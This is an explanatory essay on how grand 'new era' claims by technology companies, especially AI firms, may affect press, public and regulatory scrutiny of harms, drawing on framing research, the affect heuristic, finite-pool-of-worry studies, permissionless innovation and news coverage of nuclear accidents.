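# How Revolutionary Claims by Technology Companies Affect Public Scrutiny of AI Harms

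## What counts as revolutionary framing and as scrutiny

Companies that release a new technology often present it as the start of a new era. Ridesharing companies did this in the 2010s, as did cryptocurrency promoters around the same time, and AI companies have done it most loudly since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Some scholars and journalists who follow these industries suspect that while people argue about the new era, fewer of them ask who loses money, work or power because of the product, or who is injured or abused. Their suspicion is plausible but not obviously right, since grand claims also attract attention, some of it hostile.

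Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has promised "shared prosperity to a degree that seems unimaginable today". In *Future Fatigue*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) cites this as an example of AI hype that echoes cryptocurrency promoters' earlier promises of individual economic power. Justin Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, plays a clip in which Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok chatbot, predicts that "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively", probably by 2030 or 2031.

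Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that AI companies that dwell on the benefits can "come off like propagandists" or look as if they want to distract people from the downsides. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical study of that essay and another like it, accuses Amodei of distancing himself from the hype for a paragraph and then writing pages of it.

The question is whether sentences like Altman's make people less likely to notice and correct harms. Deployers here are the companies that release and promote a technology to the public. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the term is narrower and means whoever uses an AI system under their own authority. Under the Act, a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and the firm that built and sold the tool is a provider.

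### Frames and agendas

Much of the research on this subject starts from a definition by Robert Entman, a communication scholar. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice, understand or remember. A speaker does this to promote some view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge the people involved, or what to do about it. Entman's example is the cold war frame. American reporters who used it picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

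Salvaggio's account of Altman's message fits the same scheme. In this account, schools, health care and the environment are failing, people have lost faith in the institutions that run them, and AI offers something that progressives and free-market capitalists can both embrace. The message is that people should invest and wait for the training to finish, and that nobody has to give anything up.

Framing bears on scrutiny through what it leaves out. Most frames, Entman writes, are "defined by what they omit as well as include". A reader who meets one interpretation and knows little about any other has little to weigh it against. But people who complain about hype tend to overlook Entman's caution that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the audience. A reader with strong views on civil liberties might reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster describes it purely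 as a public health measure. Finding Altman's frame in a press release, or in the newspaper the next day, therefore doesn't show what readers came to think.

Researchers distinguish equivalence frames, which put the same fact in different words, from emphasis frames, which bring a different consideration forward. As an example of the first kind, Entman describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did. Druckman (2001) illustrates emphasis frames with a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people may judge differently depending on whether it is framed as a free speech issue or a public safety issue.

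Revolutionary framing is a kind of emphasis framing, which makes its effects hard to measure. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports that some researchers want to stop studying emphasis frames. Texts that stress different aspects of an issue also carry different information, so an experimenter can't be sure that the framing itself affected readers. The counterargument is that politicians and journalists use emphasis frames all the time, so experiments that study only equivalent wordings lose touch with real debate. In a 2018 review, Brugman and a colleague found that about nine in ten frames in political communication experiments were emphasis frames. An experiment on revolutionary claims can therefore show how a whole message affects readers, but it will usually be hard to tell which part of the message caused the effect.

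Agenda-setting, a related idea, concerns which subjects people think about at all. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about, and compared the answers with the news those voters received. The voters named the issues that had received the most coverage. McCombs and Shaw argued that readers learn "how much importance to attach to that issue" from the length and position of a story. On this view, if a newspaper runs stories about potholes on its front page for a month, more of its readers will call potholes the town's main problem, whatever the stories say about them.

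The evidence for this idea was mixed. Ten years later, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder complained in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) that follow-up research had produced "considerable confusion", with no agreement on whether the effect existed or whether the media led voters or followed them. In a later study of a local election in Machida City, near Tokyo, the correlation between newspaper coverage and voters' priorities was positive but only 0.39. Researchers also moved towards framing. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how they went from asking which issues stand out to asking which attributes of an issue stand out.

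News coverage can obscure a product's harm in at least two ways. Editors may run no story about drivers' pay, or they may run a story that mentions the pay in the eleventh paragraph as a minor drawback of a large transformation.

### The marks of revolutionary framing

Revolutionary framing means presenting a product as the start of a new era, so that people judge it mainly by its historic scale. Five features help identify it.

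- The speaker announces a break with the past. "Another revolution is rushing at us", runs one line about AI in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025), a study of the language around the chatbot's release. "Breakthrough" is the older version. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, trace that metaphor to the second half of the twentieth century, and complain that scientists and journalists use it to turn long, uncertain work into a single moment.
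- The speaker claims vast scale. Musk's comparison with all of humanity is about as large as such a claim can get, but small firms do it too. Juvo, a start-up that used mobile phone top-ups to build credit histories for people without bank accounts, projected that it could unlock $250 billion in global GDP.
- The speaker treats the change as inevitable. The sociologist Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a guest on Hendrix's programme, points out the political consequence: if the technology is coming anyway, the state seems obliged to adapt to the industry.
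- The speaker insists on urgency. Marché Arends, a South African investigative journalist on the same programme, lists "transformation", "inevitability" and change that must happen immediately among the most damaging narratives in technology news.
- The speaker promises benefit to everyone. Altman again: "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now".

A message counts as revolutionary framing if it claims both a break with the past and historic scale. Claims of inevitability, urgency and universal benefit usually accompany these and strengthen the framing. A rough test for doubtful cases is to remove everything about the new era and see what remains to judge the product by, such as a price, an error rate or a list of people it will affect. If plenty remains, the speaker was describing a product enthusiastically, but if almost nothing does, the argument was historic scale.

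A revolutionary claim with a caveat still counts as revolutionary framing. Both essays examined in *The Compulsory Imaginary* admit that things are complicated, then turn to an upside that is "so tremendous". On the study's reading, the writer gains a reputation for seriousness and the optimistic message stays intact. This is a claim about prose style, not about how readers respond, and some may well remember the caveat.

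Scale can also displace other ways of judging a technology. *After Hype*, a book about how the technology business manages expectations, describes how radical claims strain the established ways of evaluating products. Industry analysts, who rank technology vendors, had tools suited to mature products but none suited to start-ups with a vision, so they invented new ones that rate prospects instead of performance. The analysts knew they were making this change. Newspaper readers and legislators may stop asking whether a technology works, and for whom, and start asking how big it will be, without noticing that they have done so.

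### Forecasts, advertising, hype and criti-hype

The easiest way to distinguish revolutionary framing from similar ideas is through the sociology of expectations, a branch of science studies that Brown and Michael helped to found. They propose that scholars study how people use talk about the future now, "to marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty", rather than try to predict the future. In their study of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissue into people, they interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy staff, ran focus groups with members of the public, and asked them how their expectations had changed over the years. Their participants worked in or lived alongside fields that had alternated between talk of revolution and despair, and people in such fields remember the earlier promises when they hear new ones.

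Nerlich (2017) explains that portraying the future in a certain way prompts others to act now, for example by investing, and that their actions bring that future closer. A promise can therefore have large effects years before anyone can say whether it was true. It can also work against the person who made it. *After Hype* summarises research by Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, on what van Lente calls promise-requirement cycles. Funders, users and regulators turn a general promise into specific requirements, check progress against them, and withdraw support when the results disappoint. A company that promises a revolution therefore gives outsiders a standard to hold it to, but van Lente's cycle covers only whether the product arrived as promised, not whether it harmed other people.

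A forecast can be tested by waiting to see whether it comes true. Musk's sentence about 2031 is a forecast, and it becomes revolutionary framing when somebody uses it as a reason to judge AI today by its place in history. The difference is clearest when a promise has no date. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, coins the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change set so far in an undefined future that nobody can check them now. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It is unclear what exactly AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come and what it will be worth, and Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this vagueness helps its promoters. Insulin had a single, clear purpose, so everyone could have seen it fail, but promoters of a vaguer technology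 can rebrand it after a disappointment. The paper is a theoretical interpretation of public statements by AI leaders, and it explains promises without dates better than dated ones like Musk's.

A single word can also be vague. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines terms that have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. A company that calls its model "aligned" may mean that engineers trained it on a model of human preferences, while the public takes it to mean that the machine shares human values. If a critic objects to the everyday meaning, the company can say it meant the technical one. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", which doesn't require intent to deceive, only that the confusion is foreseeable and that institutions reward it. In one of their examples, a well-known research paper leaves open in its text whether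 the model is "actually" reasoning, but its title says that the method elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues infer from usage how much such words change what the public or legislators believe, and it would take surveys to settle the question.

Companies that use revolutionary framing tell people who may never buy the product, including lawmakers, that the usual comparison with rival products no longer applies. In ordinary advertising, companies ask buyers to make that comparison. American courts would call "the best coffee in town" puffery, meaning praise too vague to prove false, so a disappointed customer can't sue over it. But the claim leaves the usual standards for coffee in place.

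Hype means inflated expectations about a technology together with a surge of attention to it. "You cannot hype alone", says Jascha Bareis, a political scientist who helped to found a research group called Hype Studies in 2024, on Hendrix's programme. Revolutionary framing takes only one speaker, even if nobody listens. According to *After Hype*, specialists who coach start-ups for meetings with industry analysts advise against "game changer" and "world class", because experienced analysts take such phrases as a sign that there is little behind them. The same phrases may still impress a general audience. *After Hype* also presents the defence that innovators need some inflated expectation to get a hearing at all, and that some historians credit the dotcom boom with paying for digital infrastructure that later companies built on. This is a serious defence, and critics who treat all hype as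 lying don't really answer it, but it concerns how hype helps to get things built and barely addresses who is harmed.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism, often sincere, that accepts a company's inflated claims and merely turns them into warnings. He also objects to what critics choose to study. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of a 2024 piece by Vinsel, researchers who speak out about the harms of technology often go on to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect the technologies that hurt people now.

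### Hard cases

A definition of revolutionary framing should include true claims as well as false ones, even though a definition limited to false claims would be easier to use. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. A company that had promised its models would settle the great open problems of mathematics would have made a very grand claim that was true for this problem. In 2025 Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as lacking technical feasibility. The proof does not settle what AGI is, but it shows that large claims about AI should not all be assumed false.

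A true claim still counts as revolutionary framing if the company offers it as the main reason to approve of its product. Suppose electricity bills in a town have gone up because of a new data centre. When a reporter asks about the bills, the company's spokesperson talks about its AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Everything the spokesperson says is accurate, but the bills are still higher, and the reporter now has a more exciting story to file. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, because the problem is which facts the company chose to talk about, as in Entman's definition of framing.

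Attention to the technologies themselves has followed a similar pattern. *After Hype* recounts that industrial robots dominated public and policy discussion of automation in the 1980s, while programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factory machinery, got far less attention and arguably had more impact. The robots were real, and they were easier to picture than the controllers. This example supports only part of the argument, that a true and vivid story can draw attention away from a more important one. It concerns which machines people noticed, so showing that the neglected story is ever about victims would take separate evidence.

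A false claim is not always revolutionary framing. Suppose a company says its scooter runs forty kilometres on a charge, and it runs twenty-five. Buyers lose money and may have a good case in court, but the framing isn't revolutionary, because the company is asking them to judge the scooter by its range, which they can measure. Grand claims can be false too. Elizabeth Holmes promised that her company, Theranos, would transform blood testing, and she has become the standard example of an entrepreneur who crossed from hype into lies.

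A company's warning that its own product could cause a catastrophe is hard to classify. Like other revolutionary claims, it asserts a break with the past, vast scale and urgency, but it lacks the promise of benefit to all. Some critics hear a sales pitch in such warnings. The presenter of a Vice interview with Vinsel remarked that people say technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". But the company may also be telling the public something it needs to know. Whether a warning counts as revolutionary framing or as scrutiny depends on what listeners can do with it. "This technology may end civilisation" is revolutionary framing because it draws attention mainly to the size of the danger. "This model gives working instructions for the following attack, and we have asked the government to test it before release" is scrutiny, even though the company is scrutinising itself, because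 it names a harm and somebody responsible for preventing it.

### Scrutiny and how to measure it

Public scrutiny means attention that can lead to correction. A profile of a founder or a report on a share price counts as scrutiny only if it gives someone a reason to correct a harm and a target to act on. Scrutiny can take place at four levels, each with its own records.

| Level | What counts | Usual measure | Where the measure misleads |
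|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Reports that identify a harm and who could answer for it | Content analysis, in which coders classify a sample of articles by topic, tone and sources | A harm mentioned in passing counts the same as a harm in the headline |
| Public concern | People regard the harm as a problem that needs attention | Surveys, including questions about the most important problems | Answers shift with the wording of the question |
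| Official inquiry | Hearings, investigations, formal demands for information | Counts and dates from official records | A hearing can produce publicity and nothing else |
| Binding rules | Laws, regulations, court orders, licence conditions | Dates of adoption and entry into force, penalties imposed | A rule may go unenforced, or cover a different harm |

Some of Entman's warnings apply to the upper half of this table. Coders often count positive and negative statements and report the balance without considering which statements readers would notice. An article may contain several critical facts and still leave its main frame unchallenged, and Entman thinks reporters who follow the rules of objectivity routinely produce such articles. Survey results can also depend on how a question is framed. Entman cites research in which a majority of the American public supported the rights of people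 with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A finding that most people are worried about a technology is therefore of little use without the wording of the question.

Scrutiny can also be measured by either the number of articles about harms or their share of all coverage, and the two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about a technology in a quiet year, 20 of them about its harms. The next year a company announces a revolution, and newspapers publish 1,000 articles, 100 of them about harms. The number of articles about harms has risen fivefold, but their share has fallen from 20 to 10 percent. A critic of hype will quote the share, and a company will quote the number. The number seems more relevant if the worry is that a busy lawmaker never hears of the harm, and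 the share seems more relevant if the worry is that the lawmaker hears of it but thinks it trivial next to everything else.

The four levels can also diverge over time. Public concern may stay high for years while no legislature acts, or a regulator may open an inquiry into something most people have never heard of. So a study that finds no effect of grand claims on newspaper coverage does not rule out an effect on lawmakers, who hear from companies directly.

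The harms fall into two groups, and the measures do not capture both equally well. A distributional harm is a loss that falls on some people while others gain, as when drivers' hourly pay drops while passengers get cheaper rides. A safety harm is injury, death, abuse or loss of control that a product or its use causes, as when a driver assaults a passenger. A search of a newspaper archive for incidents will find the assault, because it has a date, a place, a victim and usually a police report. The search will miss the pay cut, which can be seen only by comparing what drivers earn now with what they earned before or would have earned otherwise, and the company often holds those figures.

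## How grand claims could reduce scrutiny, step by step

The suspicion that grand claims protect companies from scrutiny rests on four premises. Someone could accept three of them and still reject the conclusion.

1. The company's framing reaches the public. This fails if editors ignore the announcement, or if reporters quote it only to mock it. To find out, researchers would have to trace phrases from press releases into news stories, record whether reporters adopted or disputed them, and then ask a sample of people what they had heard.
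2. The framing changes what people weigh. Entman's caution applies here: people with strong views, or people who also hear the other side, may not move. An experimenter who shows one flattering text to people with no opinion, and questions them two minutes later, will probably find too large an effect. A fairer test would include a rival message, ask people how much each consideration matters to them, and question them again some weeks later.
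3. Concern about distributional and safety harms falls. But a person can care more about progress without caring less about injuries. Plenty of people love cars and want crash tests. So it isn't enough to show that a grand claim makes people like a product more. Researchers need to ask about particular harms, such as lower pay or injuries, and keep the answers apart, because concern about one may fall while concern about the other stays put.
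4. Lower concern leads to weaker inquiry and rules. But official action doesn't always follow public concern. The most useful evidence would come from places where a company made the same claims but public concern differed. If officials opened inquiries sooner where people worried more, the premise would look good.

Some evidence links concern to rules. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people perceive the coronavirus pandemic and climate change, found that people who perceived more threat also gave more support to government spending on research to reduce it, even after controlling for political orientation and demographics. But this is a correlation, and support in a survey does not mean a law will follow. Research spending is also one of the least controversial ways a government can respond to a risk.

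The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent. The chain could be shorter, though, because public opinion matters much less if companies take their framing straight to lawmakers.

### Changing the weights

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman use a simple model of how an emphasis frame works. A person judges something on several considerations. Each has a value (v), which is how good or bad the thing looks on that count, and a weight (w), which is how much that count matters to the person at the moment. The weights add up to 1. The attitude is the sum of each value times its weight:

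attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃

Suppose a voter rates an AI product's effects on progress, distribution and safety from −1 to +1. She thinks it will do a lot for progress (+0.8), but take away some people's livelihoods (−0.6) and hurt people (−0.5). At first distribution matters most to her, but after she hears a month of speeches about a new era, progress matters most. The numbers are invented to illustrate the model.

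| Consideration | Value | Weight before | Value × weight | Weight after | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | +0.8 | 0.3 | +0.24 | 0.6 | +0.48 |
| Distribution | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.2 | −0.12 |
| Safety | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Attitude | | | −0.15 | | +0.26 |

She has gone from mildly against the product to mildly in favour without changing her mind about any harm. If a pollster asked her whether the product will take away people's livelihoods, she would give the same answer in both months.

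A smaller change in weights than the one in the table would also make her attitude positive. If she puts some weight on progress and splits the rest evenly between the two harms, her attitude equals 1.35 times the weight on progress, minus 0.55. This is positive when the weight on progress is above about 0.41.

The model assumes the trade-off that critics of hype need to prove. Its weights must add up to 1, so giving progress more weight means giving something else less. But a person who hears about a new era might start caring about more things, including who gets hurt.

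### Liking a technology and fearing it less

In the model, the weights change but the voter's beliefs about harm stay fixed. A grand claim might also change those beliefs by making the product seem safer.

In surveys, the more benefit people see in a technology, the less risk they see in it. If anything, risk and benefit should rise together, because people tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain in use are mostly useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both judgements on an overall feeling of liking or disliking ("affect"). This heuristic, or mental shortcut, is easier than working out the pros and cons.

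In one of their two experiments, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to chemical plants, and about half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, which averaged −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. So people seem to rely more on the shortcut when they have little time to think, which may matter for people who only see the headline. However, the sample was small, and the gap was narrower and only borderline significant when the researchers calculated the correlation within each student's own ratings.

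The other experiment bears more directly on company claims. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Some read only that the benefits were high, while others read that the benefits were low, the risks high or the risks low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power read like a company brochure, promising almost unlimited electricity and a great contribution to national prosperity without mentioning safety.

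Students who read that nuclear power was low in risk lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't discuss benefits. Texts that described a technology's benefits as high lowered its perceived risk for all three technologies. The results matched the researchers' predictions for ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology. The exceptions were the low-benefit texts on nuclear power and food preservatives.

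Despite the average effects, the text shifted the judgement it was about in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other judgement moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent and moved the opposite way 23 percent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment using the same texts with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They registered their analysis plan in advance. The table gives the average change in the judgement that each text did not address.

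| What the text described | Judgement it left out | Predicted change | Change in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four effects replicated. The fourth had already looked weak in Oregon, and this time people who read that a technology was of little use did not conclude that it was riskier. The effect in the high-benefit row, which matters most for the argument about grand claims, did replicate.

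Efendic and colleagues did not repeat the time-limit experiment. They did not show that feelings cause the effect, and they point out that the original researchers hadn't either. More deliberate reasoning might produce the same pattern. For example, a reader might think that the government would never let the country depend on something very dangerous.

It is unclear how far this result applies to revolutionary framing. The texts listed ordinary advantages and did not announce a new era. Participants rated "risk", a measure that captures little about distributional harm. The fall was also modest, at 0.62 on a ten-point scale, and was measured right after reading.

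The table also includes a somewhat encouraging result for critics of companies. Texts about high risk lowered perceived benefit by more than texts about high benefit lowered perceived risk. This comparison is rough because the texts may not have been equally strong. But it suggests that one good report about injuries could undo the effect of more than one press release, although companies tend to issue several.

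### Limited attention

Grand claims might also reduce scrutiny just by taking up time. In a review of research on how people perceive long-term risks, Weber (2006) describes a "finite pool of worry", meaning that as people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. Weber traces the idea to work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer in 1991.

Weber's main example is an experiment in which Argentine farmers made the same planting decisions in two scenarios, one of which included a forecast of bad weather for the season. In each, they rated their worry about politics, weather, and the prices of supplies and crops from 0 to 10. With the forecast, they worried more about the weather and less about politics, though nothing political had changed. But the farmers may only have been rating politics relative to the weather. Someone who was as anxious about politics as before might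 lower a rating of 7 after giving the weather a 9.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into the country's restrictions. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent.

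Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people's attention to COVID-19 rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about it did not. The paper is some of the best evidence against the finite pool of worry, and Weber, the psychologist most associated with the idea, is one of its co-authors.

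Worry may even spread from one threat to another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, the odds of being highly worried about climate-related weather were 2.35 times as high as among those least affected. A one-time survey can't show that the war caused the worry, and some people may just give high answers to every question. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite an experiment that suggests the opposite, in which Europeans who read messages mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression became less supportive of climate policies than those who read only about climate.

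The evidence that people have a limited supply of attention is fairly good, but the evidence that they have a limited supply of worry is poor. Most revolutionary claims are promises, which don't give people something to worry about, so a limited supply of worry would matter mainly for companies' warnings of catastrophe, which other researchers have tested directly. Limited attention matters for promises too, because an article about a coming cure takes as long to read as one about a coming disaster.

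If this is right, scrutiny should fall first in newsrooms and legislatures, because reporters and hearing days are limited. A family whose electricity bill has doubled, by contrast, will keep worrying about the bill whatever newspapers print about superintelligence.

Climate change may also be a misleading comparison. Evensen and colleagues suggest that, after years of familiarity, climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's worries. People have had little time to become familiar with the harms of a two-year-old product, so their concern about those harms might be easier to displace. Testing this would require repeated surveys of the same people about a new technology, before and after a wave of grand claims.

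### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows whether a product is harmful, what happens to it depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014), a book from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argues that society should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. The burden of proof, Thierer writes, "rests on those who favor precautionary regulation". Thierer repeated the point in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, writing that the idea "switches the burden of proof to the opponents of ongoing technological change".

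The precautionary principle instead puts the burden on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), published by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, came from a meeting at the Wingspread Center in Racine, Wisconsin. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect.

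Both rules can apply without anyone announcing a revolution, but a grand claim makes caution look more expensive. Thierer writes that "we stand on the cusp of the next great industrial revolution", and cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that internet-connected devices would have an economic impact of $2.7 trillion to $6.2 trillion a year by 2025. Taken at face value, even the lower figure means that a regulator who wants a year of testing has to justify a $2.7 trillion cost if the rule delays everything by a year. If only a tenth of the forecast is real, the cost is $270 billion. Whoever supplies the forecast therefore has a lot of influence over how much proof of harm seems reasonable to ask for.

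Thierer has a serious argument for the default. People see the accident that a regulator failed to prevent, but they never see the inventions that a regulator stopped. His example is the internet, where commercial use was prohibited until 1989 and no one could know what the prohibition was preventing. But some harms are just as invisible. No one can observe the wages a driver would have earned without a new app, so a rule that requires clear evidence of actual harm will miss that loss.

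Companies also tend to hold the data that would show such a loss, so putting the burden of proof on critics probably protects companies more from complaints about distributional harm than from complaints about safety.

The argument can also affect how people see the critics. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarises a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who say that some US and UK policymakers equate precaution about technology with luddism. They blame a neoliberal and libertarian agenda, so their account is partisan, as is Thierer's. If Rosner and Bakir are right about the language, people who ask for evidence of safety first have to show that they aren't opposed to technology.

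Permissionless innovation, as Thierer defends it, still allows some scrutiny. He wants courts to enforce existing law against actual harms, and favours social pressure and education over rules made in advance. Scrutiny on this view comes later, so a critic has to explain why that would be too late.

### Waiting for the benefits

A company can also admit a harm but describe it as part of the transition to a better world. People who lose money now then seem to be going through a passing stage, and anyone who objects seems impatient. Thierer quotes a colleague, Eli Dourado, who lists "arguments over the transitional gains" alongside regulations as things that could smother new technologies. Salvaggio interprets Altman's message similarly, as telling people to invest and wait for the training to finish.

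In the voter's case, deferral changes a value but not the weights. Suppose she keeps the original weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so distribution still matters most to her, but she now believes that the lost livelihoods are temporary. Her value for distribution rises from −0.6 to −0.1, and her attitude rises from −0.15 to +0.05, even though she cares about the people who lose out as much as before.

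Thierer argues that people have usually found ways to adapt to new technologies, and some losses do pass. But a society can adapt even if particular people who lost out never do. If an illustrator loses her work at 58 and a 25-year-old finds a new kind of job ten years later, average earnings may recover completely while the illustrator's never do. To check a claim about transition costs, researchers have to follow the same individuals over time, not only the averages.

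The promoter can make such a claim easier to check by giving a date and saying who will support people until then. Without a date, nobody can point to the day when the claim failed, and the promises that Belsunces Gonçalves calls deep hype have the same weakness.

There is little evidence that deferral affects the public, and the case for it comes mostly from the way promoters talk. A simple experiment could test it by describing the same job losses to everyone, telling half of them that the losses are temporary, and comparing how many people in each group want an inquiry.

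### When a grand claim invites oversight

A company that boasts about the power of its product may frighten people into demanding control over it. Weber describes research in which people in several countries rated long lists of hazards, and two dimensions kept appearing in the ratings. "Dread risk" is high when people feel they have no control over their exposure and the consequences could be catastrophic, as with nuclear reactor accidents. "Unknown risk" is high when a hazard is new and its effects are hard to foresee, as with DNA technology. People who live with a risk every day tend to see it as smaller.

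Revolutionary claims make a product fit this description of a frightening hazard rather well. If nothing like the product has ever existed, nobody has experience with it. If its arrival is inevitable, nobody can opt out. If it will change everything, a mistake could be catastrophic. A company would attract less attention by describing its product as a slight improvement on something people already own.

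Thierer's book promotes internet-connected devices as a change to rival the first wave of the internet. In the same passage, it reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened a proceeding on their privacy and security implications and held a workshop in November 2013. The grand forecasts clearly didn't prevent the inquiry, though the timing doesn't prove that they prompted it. Thierer also concedes that talk of robots, drones and sensors everywhere is "bound to conjure up dystopian sci-fi scenarios".

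Whether a claim makes a product seem safer or less safe may depend on whether people hear it as a claim about benefit or about power. The replication by Efendic and colleagues suggests that a claim like "this will cure diseases" should make a product seem safer. Musk's prediction that AI will be smarter than all of humanity offers no obvious benefit and could easily make AI seem less safe. Most company announcements contain both kinds of claim, so an experimenter would have to vary them separately to learn the effect of each.

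Even if the fear leads to more oversight, that oversight may address a different harm. Suppose the voter hears that AI could escape human control. Her value for safety falls from −0.5 to −0.9 and its weight rises to 0.5, while the weight on progress stays at 0.3 and the weight on distribution drops to 0.2. Her attitude is now −0.33, more hostile than before, and she will probably support a strict new regulator. But the lost livelihoods matter half as much to her as before, and she may not mind if the regulator has no power to look into them.

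## How much of the companies' framing reaches the news

A company's framing has to reach people before it can affect what they consider, and researchers have mostly looked for it in the news. Editors may print the framing unchanged, quote it and dispute it, or ignore it. They may also agree with it so completely that nobody notices it is a framing, which seems to have happened with nuclear power in the United States.

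### Two reactor accidents

In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit, and part of the fuel melted. The accident hurt nobody, and the national news media took little interest. In March 1979 part of another reactor's core melted, at Three Mile Island near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The plant released small amounts of radioactive gas, with no detectable effect on the health of workers or neighbours, but the Los Angeles Times alone sent eight reporters.

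The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani compared the two cases in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), a study of television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns since 1945. They sorted the coverage into "packages", each made up of a frame and the images, slogans and comparisons that usually go with it. The progress package presents nuclear power as the next step in technological development. Gamson and Modigliani argue that it had no rival in the news in 1966. Reporters who heard about Fermi had no familiar story in which a reactor was a public danger, so they treated the meltdown as a technical mishap at one plant.

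The progress package was persuasive partly because people feared the bomb. According to *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom*, the idea of the "peaceful atom" had an "almost tranquillizing and sedative effect" on Americans who feared nuclear weapons. People who compare a reactor with a warhead, rather than with a coal plant, are unlikely to ask about safety details such as its cooling system.

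By 1979 the progress package had competition from the runaway package, in which people have built something they cannot control, and the public accountability package, in which companies put profit before safety and officials let them. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how these two became the main interpretations of Three Mile Island. Its example is a Time cover with an ominous picture of the plant and the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident. When a vice president of the plant's owner called the breakdown "a normal aberration", Time remarked that the plant's reassuring statements sounded like lines from the film's script.

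Company spokesmen supplied much of the information in both tones of coverage. The Nation's *Grace Under Pressure in Harrisburg* reported that journalists at Three Mile Island relied on a handful of public relations men, and quoted a Boston Globe correspondent who accused the press of "greedily gobbling up" whatever these men said. The nuclear industry still received some of the worst publicity it ever had. So a reporter can depend on a company for facts and still reject its framing, which matters for the evidence on AI news below.

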